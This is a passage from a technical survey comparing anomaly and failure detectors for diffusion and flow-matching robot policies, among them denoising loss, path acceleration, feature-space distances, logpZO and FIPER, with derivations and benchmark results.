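Agia and colleagues adapted the reconstruction method to diffusion policies as a baseline for their own monitor. The policy first samples a chunk $A^0$ for the current observation. The detector adds noise up to step $k$ and runs the remaining denoising steps, written here as $R_k$, to obtain a clean chunk again:

$$S_{\mathrm{rec}}(O) = \mathbb{E}_{A^0,\,\varepsilon,\,k}\left\lVert A^0 - R_k\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,A^0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\varepsilon,\; O\right)\right\rVert^2$$

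The method averages the reconstruction error over 256 chunks and noise levels of 5, 10, 25 and 50 steps out of 100. If every chunk goes through all four levels, each chunk needs 90 denoiser calls, for a total of 23,040 per decision. Generating the chunks takes another 25,600 calls. A graphics card can process the chunks in parallel, but the longest reconstruction still takes 50 sequential steps.

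The training loss avoids the long chain. The detector adds noise to the chunk in the same way, calls the denoiser once, and compares the predicted noise with the noise it added:

$$S_{\mathrm{loss}}(O) = \mathbb{E}_{A^0,\,\varepsilon,\,k}\left\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,A^0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\varepsilon,\; O,\; k\right)\right\rVert^2$$

With 256 chunks and ten noise levels, computing the loss takes 2,560 calls, a ninth as many as reconstruction. The calls are independent, so they can all run at once if the hardware has the capacity. Agia and colleagues call the added computation negligible, which is fair for a policy with 100 denoising steps. But a policy with four steps needs only 1,024 calls to generate 256 chunks, so computing the loss would take more computation than sampling.

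Both detectors also have a version that uses the previous observation, which is another way to check consistency over time. It joins the actions the robot has just executed to the new plan for the following timesteps, giving a complete chunk that starts at the previous decision. It then adds noise to this chunk and denoises it conditioned on the previous observation. A large error means the policy would probably not have generated the new plan from that observation.

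The results below come from the Close Box rollouts with mostly erratic failures, which Agia and colleagues also used to test STAC.

| Anomaly score | Extra denoiser calls | True positive rate | True negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 23,040 | 37% | 96% | 76% |
| Reconstruction, previous observation | 23,040 | 92% | 97% | 95% |
| Training loss | 2,560 | 100% | 91% | 94% |
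| Training loss, previous observation | 2,560 | 100% | 79% | 86% |

Plain reconstruction's 76% is only nine points better than never raising an alarm. The training loss did far better with much less computation, coming within two points of STAC's 96%. On rescaled boxes, it raised its first alarm after 14.5 seconds on average, about the same as STAC, and it raised no alarm in 94% of successful rollouts.

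Agia and colleagues tried several sets of noise levels for reconstruction and got comparable results, so the choice of levels probably doesn't explain the gap. A full chain of denoising steps may pull the chunk back to something the policy would normally generate, which would hide the errors of individual steps.

Using the previous observation more than doubled the reconstruction method's detection rate, but it lowered the loss method's true negative rate on rescaled boxes from 94% to 37%. On Push-T, it helped only marginally, if at all, and none of the denoising detectors matched STAC. Agia and colleagues suggest that the denoising detectors did well on Close Box because the task allows fewer ways of acting.

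### How a policy can denoise its own mistakes

A policy's detector tests an action chunk that the policy itself has just generated for the same observation, whereas an image detector tests a picture from outside the model. If the policy is confident in a wrong action, adding noise to that action and then denoising it leads back to the same action, so the error is small.

A case with one action dimension shows this exactly. Suppose the policy's actions in some scene follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the denoiser matches that distribution perfectly. It still cannot tell precisely how much of a noisy action is noise, so its expected loss on the policy's own actions is

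$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta)^2\right] = \frac{\bar\alpha_k s^2}{\bar\alpha_k s^2 + 1 - \bar\alpha_k}$$

This expression depends on the spread of the policy's actions but not on their mean, so a right action and a wrong one with the same spread give the same loss. The loss can therefore make a safe, familiar scene look more unusual than a confident mistake. At the noise level where $\bar\alpha_k = 0.5$, a confident mistake with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01. A familiar scene with two good routes, at −1 and 1 and each with the same standard deviation, gives about 0.45, because the noisy action could often have come from either route.

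Reconstruction behaves similarly. If the detector adds so much noise that nothing of the original remains, the reconstruction is an independent sample, and the average squared error is twice the output variance. Tasks with several good routes should therefore be hard for both methods, which fits the weaker results on Push-T.

But on Close Box, the loss was 22 points more accurate than output variance. The loss used 256 chunks and output variance used 32, but the larger batch alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A trained denoiser does not match one distribution perfectly at every noise level, especially when the observation is unfamiliar. Its outputs at different noise levels may therefore be inconsistent, and the loss can detect this even when the sampled chunks are similar. This explanation is consistent with the Close Box results, but Agia and colleagues did not test it.

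### Asking for help and starting a recovery

Diff-DAgger (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2025) uses the policy's own loss to decide when a robot should ask a human to take over. It builds on DAgger, a training method in which a human corrects the robot in situations the robot has reached by itself, and the corrections become new training data. A false alarm mostly wastes the human's time, while a missed alarm leaves the policy without a correction it needs.

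*The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares nine failure detectors, including a version of Diff-DAgger for flow matching. This version adds noise to the generated actions, using 32 random combinations of noise and noise level, and averages the flow-matching loss over them. The tests covered four policies on two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO (tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa (kitchen tasks). All nine detectors used the same alarm rule, with thresholds set to give false alarms in about 10% of successful rollouts.

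Diff-DAgger's loss caught 52% of failures on average, but its results varied widely. With the VLA-JEPA policy, it caught 86% of failures on LIBERO, the highest rate of the nine detectors, and 16% on RoboCasa, the lowest. A developer who tested the loss on one set of tasks would learn little about how it performs on another, even with the same type of policy.

A robot can also respond to a high denoising error by itself. Kumar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusing Trajectory Optimization Problems for Recovery During Multi-Finger Manipulation*, studied a robot hand that turns a screwdriver or a valve. If a finger slips, the hand has to notice and reposition it before continuing. They use a diffusion model that has learned complete trajectories of normal operation. For the current state, the detector samples several trajectories $x$ and computes for each

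$$L(x) = \frac13 \sum_{k \in \{5,\,10,\,15\}} \mathrm{KL}\left(q(x^{k-1}\mid x^k, x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(x^{k-1}\mid x^k)\right)$$

These are three terms of the variational bound, so each trajectory needs three more denoiser calls after the model has generated it. Kumar and colleagues call $L$ a likelihood, and their hand starts a recovery when the average of $L$ over trajectories is low. A KL divergence grows as denoising gets worse, so the printed formula presumably lacks a minus sign.

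The trajectories contain the positions of the hand and the object as well as the commands, so the denoising error can directly reflect an unusual state. A diffusion policy's error is measured only on the actions.

Kumar and colleagues also use the same model to find a recovery goal. They start denoising conditioned on the current state and drop the condition partway through, so that denoising moves towards a familiar state that still resembles the current one. On a physical screwdriver task, recovery improved performance by 96%. This figure measures the whole system, including recovery planning, rather than the accuracy of the detector alone.

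### Reading the path between an image and noise

The probability-flow ODE connects every image to a noise vector by a path. Heng and colleagues' detector, DiffPath, measures the shape of this path instead of the likelihood. It starts from the image, follows the ODE to the noise in discrete steps, and records the denoiser's output at each one. Two quantities summarise the path:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \left\lVert \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right\rVert^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\sum_t \left\lVert \partial_t \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right\rVert^2}$$

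One statistic measures how fast the sample moves, in rescaled coordinates, and another measures how much that movement changes, which Heng and colleagues call curvature. The detector approximates the time derivative by subtracting successive outputs, so it needs no automatic differentiation. It then fits a smooth density to the values that familiar images produce and flags an image if its value is rare, whether high or low.

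The theoretical motivation is an identity that expresses the KL divergence between two distributions as an integral of the squared difference between their denoisers. Using it directly would require a separate denoiser for the unfamiliar data. Heng and colleagues found that a single model trained on a varied set of photographs also maps images from other datasets approximately to Gaussian noise, so they use that model for every dataset.

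For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the AUC was 0.856 for the first quantity, 0.965 for the second, and 0.091 for the bound. Some of the improvement may come from broader training data, because the bound came from a model trained on CIFAR-10 and the other two from a model trained on ImageNet. A version called DiffPath-6D combines several such measurements.

Heng and colleagues also work through an example with two Gaussian distributions, where both quantities are proportional to the distance of the mean from the origin. The quantities therefore help detect unfamiliar data that lie farther from the origin, but they would be the same for distributions with means $a$ and $-a$. A summary of the path's shape discards its direction, so very different inputs can have similar summaries.

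DiffPath makes one network call per step, and each step depends on the one before. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, put the typical cost of earlier diffusion-based detectors, DiffPath among them, at 10 to 1,000 calls. Their own detector looks at one or two noise levels without following the path. It uses the fact that, averaged over samples from a density $p$, the squared length of the gradient of $\log p$ equals the curvature of $\log p$ with its sign reversed. The detector computes the ratio of the two for a single sample:

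$$T(x) = \frac{\lVert \nabla \log p(x)\rVert^2}{-\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2 \log p(x)}$$

For a $d$-dimensional Gaussian centred at zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, this ratio is $\lVert x\rVert^2/(d\sigma^2)$, which is close to 1 in the typical set and zero at the centre. The ratio can therefore flag inputs whose likelihood is too high, which a plain likelihood threshold accepts.

SCOPED gets the gradient from the denoiser and estimates the curvature with the Hutchinson estimator, which needs one product with a random vector and takes about as much computation as another forward pass. On images, SCOPED evaluates the ratio at two noise levels, one almost noiseless and one moderate, and keeps the higher anomaly score. This requires two forward passes and two products, all of which can run in parallel. Barkley and colleagues report that, across four image datasets, SCOPED beat most diffusion-based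 detectors and came close to the most accurate ones.

Barkley and colleagues also tested it on simulated robots, including a humanoid that had learned either to stand or to walk. The diffusion model learned transitions, each consisting of an observation, an action, the next observation and a reward. Familiar transitions gave ratios near 1, and transitions from the other task gave higher and more scattered values. They describe this pair as trivially separable and treat it as a sanity check.

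SCOPED would be less informative if it were applied to a diffusion policy's own action chunks. The model in the humanoid test learns the distribution of observations, but a policy learns only the distribution of actions given an observation. If the policy's denoiser is accurate for its own action distribution, the two averages in the ratio balance in every scene, familiar or not, because the policy generated the chunks. The ratio is also noisier for small outputs. For a Gaussian, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/d}$, which is 0.03 for a small colour image with 3,072 values but 0.25 for a Push-T chunk with 32.

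### Acceleration during ordinary sampling

A detector for images has to compute the denoising path as an extra step, but a flow-matching policy already follows such a path each time it generates an action chunk. A monitor can therefore record the velocities without extra network calls. Rao and colleagues used these velocities to define an anomaly score called denoising acceleration, or accel.

The velocity field that minimises the flow-matching loss has a simple form. Let $m$ be the average of all clean chunks that could have produced the current noisy chunk $A^\tau$. Then

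$$v(A^\tau, \tau, O) = \frac{m - A^\tau}{1-\tau}$$

so the chunk always heads for the current best guess of where it will end up. Differentiating along the path, and using the fact that $dA^\tau/d\tau = v$, gives

$$\frac{dv}{d\tau} = \frac{1}{1-\tau}\left(\frac{dm}{d\tau} - v\right) + \frac{m - A^\tau}{(1-\tau)^2} = \frac{1}{1-\tau}\,\frac{dm}{d\tau}$$

The velocity changes only when the guess changes. If the observation allows a single action, the guess is correct from the start and the chunk moves in a straight line at constant speed. If several actions are possible, the guess starts near their average and shifts as the chunk commits to one of them, which bends the path. Over the first $p$ steps, with velocities $v_0, \dots, v_{p-1}$, accel is

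$$\mathrm{accel}_p = \frac{p\sum_{t=1}^{p-1}\lVert v_t - v_{t-1}\rVert}{\sum_{t=0}^{p-1}\lVert v_t\rVert}$$

Dividing by the velocities makes the result independent of the overall scale of the motion. Rao and colleagues show that accel grows in proportion to the variance of the action distribution when that variance is small, provided the velocity field is exact and the calculation stays away from the end of the path.

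They checked this on trained policies by sampling several chunks for the same observation and measuring how far apart the chunks were. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the rank correlation between this spread and accel over the full path ranged from 0.38 to 0.83. Measuring accel only up to the best point on the path raised the range to 0.59–0.84, but they chose that point after seeing the results.

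A single pass therefore approximates the spread of many samples fairly well, but it shares that spread's main weakness as a warning sign, which is that the spread can also be large for familiar observations with more than one correct action. Rao and colleagues' illustrations use a small network trained on six observations, three of which have two correct actions. The network's final actions had a spread of 0.75 for one of those three and 0.44 for an observation it had never seen. Rao and colleagues picked the most extreme example of each kind, so these numbers are not averages. Still, a threshold on the spread that caught the unfamiliar observation would also have flagged the familiar one.

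In the comparison of failure detectors, Rao and colleagues used accel without the last step and only for the actions that the robot executes.

| Anomaly score | Extra requirement | Failures detected, average | Lowest and highest of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accel | none | 66% | 40%, 87% |
| Straightness of the path | none | 65% | 42%, 87% |
| STAC | 32 sampled chunks | 60% | 6%, 90% |
| Action-chunk entropy | 32 sampled chunks | 55% | 25%, 85% |
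| Diff-DAgger's loss | 32 noisy copies | 52% | 16%, 86% |
| Classifier on internal activations | 32 labelled rollouts, half of them failures | 68% | 23%, 83% |

Straightness is the direct distance from the starting noise to the finished chunk, divided by the length of the path. It performed almost as well as accel, which suggests that the exact formula matters little.

STAC's low average comes mainly from one test. In RoboCasa, π0.5 executed each chunk in full before planning again, so successive plans shared no timesteps for STAC to compare. Without that test, STAC and accel both average 68%. Accel's main advantages over STAC are therefore that it needs no extra samples and still works when plans don't overlap.

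Accel's alarms came a median of 18 to 34 decisions before the end of the failed rollout, depending on the test. A failed rollout runs until time is up, so this figure doesn't show how soon the alarm followed the error. In one example that does show the delay, a robot dropped a pitcher at about its 21st decision, accel rose sharply, and the alarm followed several decisions later.

Many of the failures that accel missed were confident mistakes. In one, the robot was supposed to turn off a stove burner but turned on a different one, and accel stayed low throughout. Rao and colleagues attribute this to the vision-language backbone, which misinterpreted the instruction before the action generator began. Accel also missed failures in precise tasks, such as pressing a small microwave button, where a tiny error causes failure. Many false alarms occurred when the robot fumbled and then recovered,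 so the detector had flagged a real problem, but the simulator scored only the final outcome.

### Straight paths and short chains

Accel can work as an OOD detector only if unfamiliar observations bend the path, and the evidence on this conflicts. Rao and colleagues found sharply curved paths for unfamiliar observations, both in their small network and in π0.5. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) reports that ordinary flow-matching models produce efficient, straight paths for unfamiliar inputs, and that these paths look just like valid ones. It attributes this to the smoothness of the network and proposes a training method that makes the paths diverge.

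In an unfamiliar scene, the denoising path bends if the action distribution widens and stays straight if the network's outputs concentrate on one action. Which of these happens depends on how the network extrapolates, and likelihood depends on this too. In the same paper, DiffPath reached AUCs between 0.86 and 0.99 on scientific data, but it used diffusion models trained separately for the purpose, whose ODE paths are naturally curved. Those results don't carry over to flow matching.

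Xu and colleagues train a second flow, separate from the policy, to carry observations from successful demonstrations to noise along straight lines. They treat a curved path as a warning that the observation is out of distribution. This detector checks the observation instead of the action and needs an extra network.

Accel must also be calculated from few denoising steps. Four steps give only four velocities and three differences between them. The table illustrates the expected effect with the Gaussian example from the discussion of likelihood, giving accel over the full path for a single action with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.3.

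| Denoising steps | Standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 0.3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 3.1 |
| Infinitely many | 1.22 | 1.79 | 1.5 |

The variance differs by a factor of nine, and the four-step sampler reflects this best. With more steps, the sampler resolves a sharp change of velocity just before the end of the path. This change occurs even when the distribution is extremely narrow, so a standard deviation of 0.01 would still give 1.02 with infinitely many steps. Leaving out the last part of the path therefore helps. With four steps, stopping before the last velocity raises the ratio from 6.8 to 8.9. The values also change with the number of steps, so a developer who changes the sampler has to set the threshold again.

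The number of denoising steps also made little difference in Rao and colleagues' experiments. When they ran π0.5 on LIBERO with 4 to 20 steps, the best correlation with the spread of sampled chunks stayed between about 0.76 and 0.79, and it usually occurred around 40% of the way along the path. Changing the number of steps for GR00T did not significantly change the share of failures detected. Two steps would leave only one velocity difference, and a policy that generates its chunk in one step would leave none.

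## Distances and densities in feature space

Most of the anomaly scores discussed so far depend on the policy's own actions, so they can all miss a wrong action when the policy is confident in it. A feature-space detector instead compares the current situation with recorded ones, so it can flag an unfamiliar scene even when all the sampled action chunks agree. It is difficult to decide which features to compare.

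### Which layer and which denoising step

A denoiser produces many feature vectors for each decision, whereas a classifier produces one per image. In a transformer denoiser, which keeps a separate vector for each element of its input, every layer computes one vector per action at each denoising step. The policy of Black and colleagues, which generates 50 actions in 10 steps, therefore produces 500 vectors per layer for every decision. All of these vectors also change with the starting noise.

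The flow-matching objective gives some idea of what the vectors contain. At the first step, the chunk is pure noise $\varepsilon$ and carries no information about the finished actions. The velocity field that minimises the training loss is therefore

$$v(\varepsilon, 0, O) = \mathbb{E}[A \mid O] - \varepsilon$$

At an early denoising step, the last layer has to encode the average of all the actions that suit the observation, together with the noise. On Push-T, if the tip can pass the block on either side, this average may run through the block, a plan the policy would never carry out. By the last steps, the action chunk has settled on one route, and the same layer describes that route in detail.

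At the first step, a detector can remove the effect of the noise by feeding in the same noise vector at every decision, which takes one extra network call. This works less well at later steps, because the fixed noise also helps determine which route the chunk takes. The formula does not show which step best separates success from failure, so a developer has to find it by experiment.

### Learning from the features of failed rollouts

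Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, trained a failure detector on the internal features of vision-language-action models, generalist policies that receive camera images and a written instruction. They used the final-layer vectors, just before the policy turns them into a velocity field or discrete action tokens. They tried several ways of combining these vectors into one and kept the version that did best on held-out rollouts of the training tasks. They left combining features from several layers to future work.

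The detector is deliberately small, with only one or two layers. In one version, a feed-forward network $g$ turns the combined vector $e_i$ at each decision into a number, a sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes it between 0 and 1, and the anomaly score is the running total:

$$s_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_i))$$

Training pushes $s_t$ towards $t$ in failed rollouts and towards zero in successful ones. The other version uses a recurrent network and outputs a value between 0 and 1 without summing. Both versions need only one label per rollout, so nobody has to mark when the robot went wrong.

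The idea came from a two-dimensional plot of the features of π0-FAST, a policy that generates action tokens. Features from failing rollouts of different tasks gathered in one region. In one rollout, the features entered that region after the robot dropped a pot. The plot is weak evidence about diffusion policies, because such plots can distort distances and π0-FAST does not denoise its actions. Two tests on π0, which uses flow matching, provide better evidence. One used ten simulated tabletop tasks from LIBERO, with three held out. The other used SimplerEnv, a simulated copy of real robot setups, with four tasks for each of two robots and one held out per robot. The table gives the AUC for separating failed rollouts from successful ones.

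| Anomaly score | LIBERO, training tasks | LIBERO, new tasks | SimplerEnv, training tasks | SimplerEnv, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, feed-forward | 0.735 | 0.733 | 0.895 | 0.848 |
| SAFE, recurrent | 0.770 | 0.711 | 0.889 | 0.801 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.771 | 0.743 | 0.884 | 0.528 |
| Nearest neighbours, cosine distance | 0.758 | 0.703 | 0.902 | 0.713 |
| Variance of ten sampled chunks | 0.772 | 0.752 | 0.684 | 0.679 |

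On LIBERO, the trained detector was no better than the variance of ten chunks, which needs no training. On SimplerEnv it was far better, and its performance dropped much less on new tasks than that of the distance-based methods. This new-task result depends on a single task per robot in each of three random splits, so it could change substantially with other tasks. Averaged over all the simulated tests, including those with token-based policies, the two versions of SAFE reached 0.780 and 0.770 on new tasks, compared with 0.739 for the best distance-based method.

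Failed rollouts are longer, which may help the feed-forward version because its running total can only grow and Gu and colleagues calculate the AUC from each rollout's highest value. The recurrent version has no running total and did about as well on average, so length is unlikely to explain the whole result.

SAFE adds less than a millisecond per decision, whereas drawing ten chunks instead of one makes π0 take 1.52 times as long. The main burden of using SAFE is collecting failures. To test it on a physical arm, Gu and colleagues recorded 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts for each of 13 tasks, or 390 failures in total. The feed-forward version performed best in those tests, followed by a plain nearest-neighbour distance.

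Gu and colleagues also used failed rollouts. They stored vectors from successful and failed rollouts in separate sets, then subtracted the distance to the failed set from the distance to the successful set. A scene far from both sets can score near zero, so the score measures resemblance to known failures more than unfamiliarity. Rao and colleagues' comparison suggests that failure labels do not always add much. A classifier on internal activations caught barely more failures than denoising acceleration, which uses no labelled failures.

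### The observation embedding

Most other feature-space detectors use the observation embedding rather than the denoiser. The policy computes this embedding once per decision, before any noise enters, so ordinary OOD detection methods apply without modification.

A common choice of distance is the Mahalanobis distance. The detector computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the embeddings from familiar rollouts, and assigns a new embedding $e$ the distance

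$$d(e) = \sqrt{(e-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (e-\mu)}$$

The inverse covariance scales each deviation by the normal variation in that direction. Suppose two uncorrelated numbers in the embedding have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A shift of 0.5 in the first gives a distance of 0.5, while the same shift in the second gives 5. If the embeddings follow a single Gaussian, ranking them by this distance is the same as ranking them by density.

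The covariance matrix becomes hard to estimate as the embedding grows. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, the policy's observation vector has 274 numbers in most simulated tasks and 6,732 in one of the tasks on physical robots. The covariance matrix for the larger vector has about 22.7 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse unless it is estimated from more than 6,732 embeddings. A developer would have to compress the embedding or add a correction to the matrix.

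A distance that perfectly detects unfamiliar inputs can still be a poor predictor of failure. In the Close Box task, the three embedding detectors of Agia and colleagues flagged every success and every failure on rescaled boxes. The thresholds were reasonable, since the same detectors raised no alarm in 95% to 98% of successful rollouts on boxes of familiar size.

The three embeddings reacted very differently to the new boxes. In failed rollouts, the first alarm came after an average of 1.6 seconds with the policy's own encoder, 8.2 seconds with CLIP, an image encoder trained on captioned pictures, and 15.5 seconds with a ResNet, a standard convolutional network. Agia and colleagues add up the distances over the rollout, so even a slightly unusual embedding will cross the threshold if it stays that way for long enough.

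A better encoder would not solve this problem, because the distance depends only on the observation. If a developer keeps the encoder and retrains the denoiser until the policy can close large boxes, the failure rate falls but every distance stays the same. Whether an unfamiliar scene leads to failure depends on how the denoiser generalises, which the distance does not measure.

### Clusters and random networks

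FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues' framework, keeps the observation embedding but replaces the simple distance with a score learned from successful demonstrations. It computes an anomaly score from the latest observation, the generated actions or both, and compares that score with a threshold that varies over the rollout. Xu and colleagues tried nine anomaly scores in the framework, including STAC and the smoothness measure SPARC.

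The simplest method that uses embeddings is PCA-kmeans, which another group developed for a fleet of robots. Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses the embeddings to the directions in which they vary most. K-means then sorts them into 64 clusters, and the anomaly score is the distance from a new embedding to the nearest cluster centre. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, this allows for several kinds of familiar scenes. But the compression discards directions in which the demonstrations hardly varied, and a new scene may be unusual in exactly those directions.

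Random network distillation measures unfamiliarity by how badly a network predicts the output of another one. The detector creates a target network $g$ with random weights and never changes it. It then trains a predictor $f$ to reproduce the target's output on familiar data. The anomaly score for a new input is the remaining error:

$$S_{\mathrm{RND}}(O) = \lVert f(O) - g(O) \rVert^2$$

The target's output is arbitrary, and the predictor is trained to match it only on the training data. The method works only if the predictor generalises poorly, because a predictor that matched the target everywhere would have no error on unfamiliar inputs either. Xu and colleagues give both networks the action chunk as well as the observation, so their version can also react to an unusual combination of the two.

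### A density without the divergence integral

The anomaly score that Xu and colleagues propose themselves, logpZO, comes from a density model of the observations. Like their detector based on curved paths, it uses a second flow that carries observation embeddings to Gaussian noise. With $O$ for the embedding and $Z$ for noise, the network learns

$$f(O_s, s) \approx Z - O, \qquad O_s = O + s(Z - O), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

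To test a new observation, the detector follows this flow from the embedding to a noise vector $Z_O$ and uses its squared length $\lVert Z_O\rVert^2$ as the anomaly score. If the observation resembles the training data, $Z_O$ should look like a typical Gaussian sample. An unusually long vector suggests that the observation came from outside the training distribution.

The full log-density of the embedding has two parts:

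$$\log p(O) = \log \mathcal{N}(Z_O; 0, I) + \int_0^1 \nabla\cdot f(O_s, s)\, ds$$

where $O_s$ now follows the learned flow. The second part is the divergence integral, which needs the network's derivatives. Xu and colleagues also tested the full log-density. They expected logpZO to do better because the integral is hard to estimate in high dimensions, and logpZO did rank higher in their experiments. Dropping the integral also has some support from image models, where the volume term was what made house numbers look more familiar than photographs of animals.

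But the integral can contain nearly all the information about whether an observation is familiar. Suppose each observation is a single number instead of an embedding, and the demonstrations put an object at −1 or 1 equally often, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each. An exact flow in one dimension preserves order, so it sends the middle of the data to the middle of the Gaussian. The midpoint between the two places, where no demonstration put the object, therefore lands at zero, which is the value that looks most familiar when the integral is left out.

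| Object position | Distance to nearest cluster centre | Mahalanobis distance | logpZO | Full log-density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (centre of a cluster) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| 1.3 (just outside it) | 0.3 | 1.3 | 10.3 | −3.8 |
| 0 (midpoint) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −48.6 |

The flow compresses almost the whole gap between the clusters into a tiny region around zero. The divergence integral measures this compression and accounts for 47.7 of the 48.6 nats by which the midpoint's log-density falls below zero. logpZO omits the integral, so it ranks the points in the same wrong order as the Mahalanobis distance, even though the flow has learned that there are two clusters. The distance to the nearest cluster centre ranks them correctly and needs no neural network beyond the encoder.

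Flagging unusually short vectors would not help much with a real embedding. For a 274-dimensional Gaussian, the squared length averages 274 with a standard deviation of 23. If one dimension contributes 0 instead of its usual 1 and the others look normal, the change is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

This illustration applies when the detector follows the flow from $s = 0$ to $s = 1$, as the main text of Xu and colleagues' paper describes. Their appendix gives a one-step shortcut, $Z_O = O + f(O, 0)$, which would be useless with a perfectly trained network. At $s = 0$ the network's input is the embedding $O$ itself, and the noise $Z$ is independent of $O$ with mean zero, so the best prediction of $Z - O$ is $-O$. The shortcut would therefore give $Z_O = O - O = 0$ for every familiar observation.

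The one-step version therefore measures how far the network's output deviates from the rule "return the input with its sign reversed". It resembles random network distillation, with a fixed rule in place of the random target. The rule is so simple that a network could also learn to apply it to unfamiliar inputs, which would then have anomaly scores near zero. The good results below suggest that the trained networks did not extend the rule to unfamiliar inputs that well, but Xu and colleagues do not analyse the one-step version in this way.

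### How the detectors ranked

The simulated comparison uses the same 16 rankings in which STAC came first four times. Tests on physical robots gave 12 rankings, from folding a red towel and cleaning up a spill.

| Anomaly score | In the top three, simulation (of 16) | First, simulation | In the top three, hardware (of 12) | First, hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 11 | 9 or 10 | 9 | 7 |
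| Random network distillation | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| PCA-kmeans | 3 | 0 | 7 | 1 |

Xu and colleagues are inconsistent about how many first places logpZO took in simulation, giving both nine and ten. Part of its lead comes from weighted accuracy, which, when the policy usually succeeds, favours detectors that raise many alarms. Random network distillation did better at keeping both false alarms and missed failures low. If the best anomaly score is picked separately for each setting, balanced accuracy averages about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware. A developer who had to choose one score in advance could not expect to do better.

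Other studies found a smaller gap between logpZO and random network distillation. Gu and colleagues trained both methods on successes and failures. On new tasks, logpZO had an average AUC of 0.710, random network distillation 0.660, and PCA-kmeans 0.584. The AUCs of logpZO and random network distillation were about 0.09 lower on the new tasks than on the training tasks, which Gu and colleagues describe as overfitting.

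The alarms in Xu and colleagues' examples often came at sensible moments. The anomaly score jumped when the square nut slipped from the gripper and when a hammer fell during the handover between two arms. But Xu and colleagues noticed that the learned detectors sometimes rely on simple parts of the robot state, such as whether the gripper is open or closed, and make little use of the camera images. A dropped object changes how far the gripper closes, so the detector may have caught the drop without using the images. In that case, it would miss an error that leaves the gripper reading normal, such as placing the nut crookedly.

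The detection methods showed the same weakness on physical robots as on Close Box. Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula next to it for the folding task, and used a green towel for the spill task, although the training data had only white and grey towels. With thresholds set on ordinary scenes, most methods did worse, and the true negative rate was sometimes close to zero. The flow-matching policy still succeeded in 76% of 50 rollouts with the green towel, so such a detector would interrupt a robot that was usually succeeding.

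Xu and colleagues suggest that many of these successes were poor, with slow or jittery motion, and perhaps warranted an alarm. That is plausible, but the detectors could also have been reacting to the colour of the towel, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Recording the robot's motion with a white towel and replaying it with a green one would help, because only the appearance would differ.

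Setting the threshold from successful rollouts in the changed scene improved the results, and took 17 rollouts for the crumpled towel and 20 for the green one. This is practical when a robot moves to a new workplace and stays there, but it does not help with an unexpected change. In simulation, however, thresholds from the unshifted scenes still worked after the camera moved.

### Requiring an unusual action as well

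Relying on unfamiliar observations alone causes too many false alarms, so a monitor can require a second sign of trouble. FIPER, by Römer and colleagues, applies random network distillation to the observation embedding and calculates the action-chunk entropy of a batch of sampled chunks. It adds up each quantity over a window of recent decisions and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds.

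Both networks in the distillation part reuse the policy's frozen encoder, so they only have to learn from a short vector. The target has four layers and the predictor six, which ensures the predictor can match the target on familiar data. This made it possible to train on 50 successful rollouts per simulated task and 10 per physical task.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks. In Sorting and Stacking, a simulated arm handles blocks, and in Pretzel, a physical arm folds a rope. The data for Push-T and Push Chair came from Agia and colleagues. The table gives balanced accuracy.

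| Task | PCA-kmeans | logpZO | Random network distillation | Action-chunk entropy | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 56% | 67% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Stacking | 75% | 69% | 70% | 73% | 73% |
| Push-T | 58% | 55% | 55% | 71% | 71% |
| Pretzel | 65% | 65% | 72% | 82% | 85% |
| Push Chair | 50% | 92% | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| Average | 61% | 69% | 67% | 74% | 78% |

FIPER has the best average, but on the three simulated tasks it is at most one point better than entropy alone. The gain comes from the two physical tasks, mainly Push Chair, which has a very small test set. So the evidence that combining the two signals helps is weaker than the average suggests.

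On Push-T, all the observation detectors performed close to chance, although Agia and colleagues had found that feature distance predicted failure well there. The difference could come from how the anomaly scores are added up. Agia and colleagues sum them over the entire rollout, and Römer and colleagues found that such a sum recognises failed rollouts mainly because they are longer. Using a window of recent decisions removes that advantage. The two studies also used different detectors, so the comparison is not exact.

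Performance depends heavily on how the two signals are combined. With the thresholds that gave the best overall results, requiring both signals for an alarm caught 91% of failures and raised no alarm in 65% of successful rollouts. Accepting either signal caught every failure but raised no alarm in only 5% of successful rollouts. With a stricter kind of threshold, requiring both caught 72% of failures and raised no alarm in 84% of successful rollouts.

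Even in the better setting, FIPER interrupts about a third of successful rollouts. The rate could be higher on a new task, because Römer and colleagues chose the window length and the kind of threshold by comparing results on the test tasks. They did the same for the competing methods, so this should not favour FIPER much over them.

Because FIPER raises an alarm only when both signals are high, it also misses any failure that either signal misses. In Cover Object, where the policy confidently releases the cloth too early, the observation signal could detect the object's new position, but low entropy could still prevent an alarm. FIPER can also miss a failure in a familiar scene because the embedding is ordinary, even though the entropy is high.

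### Watching only the robot's path

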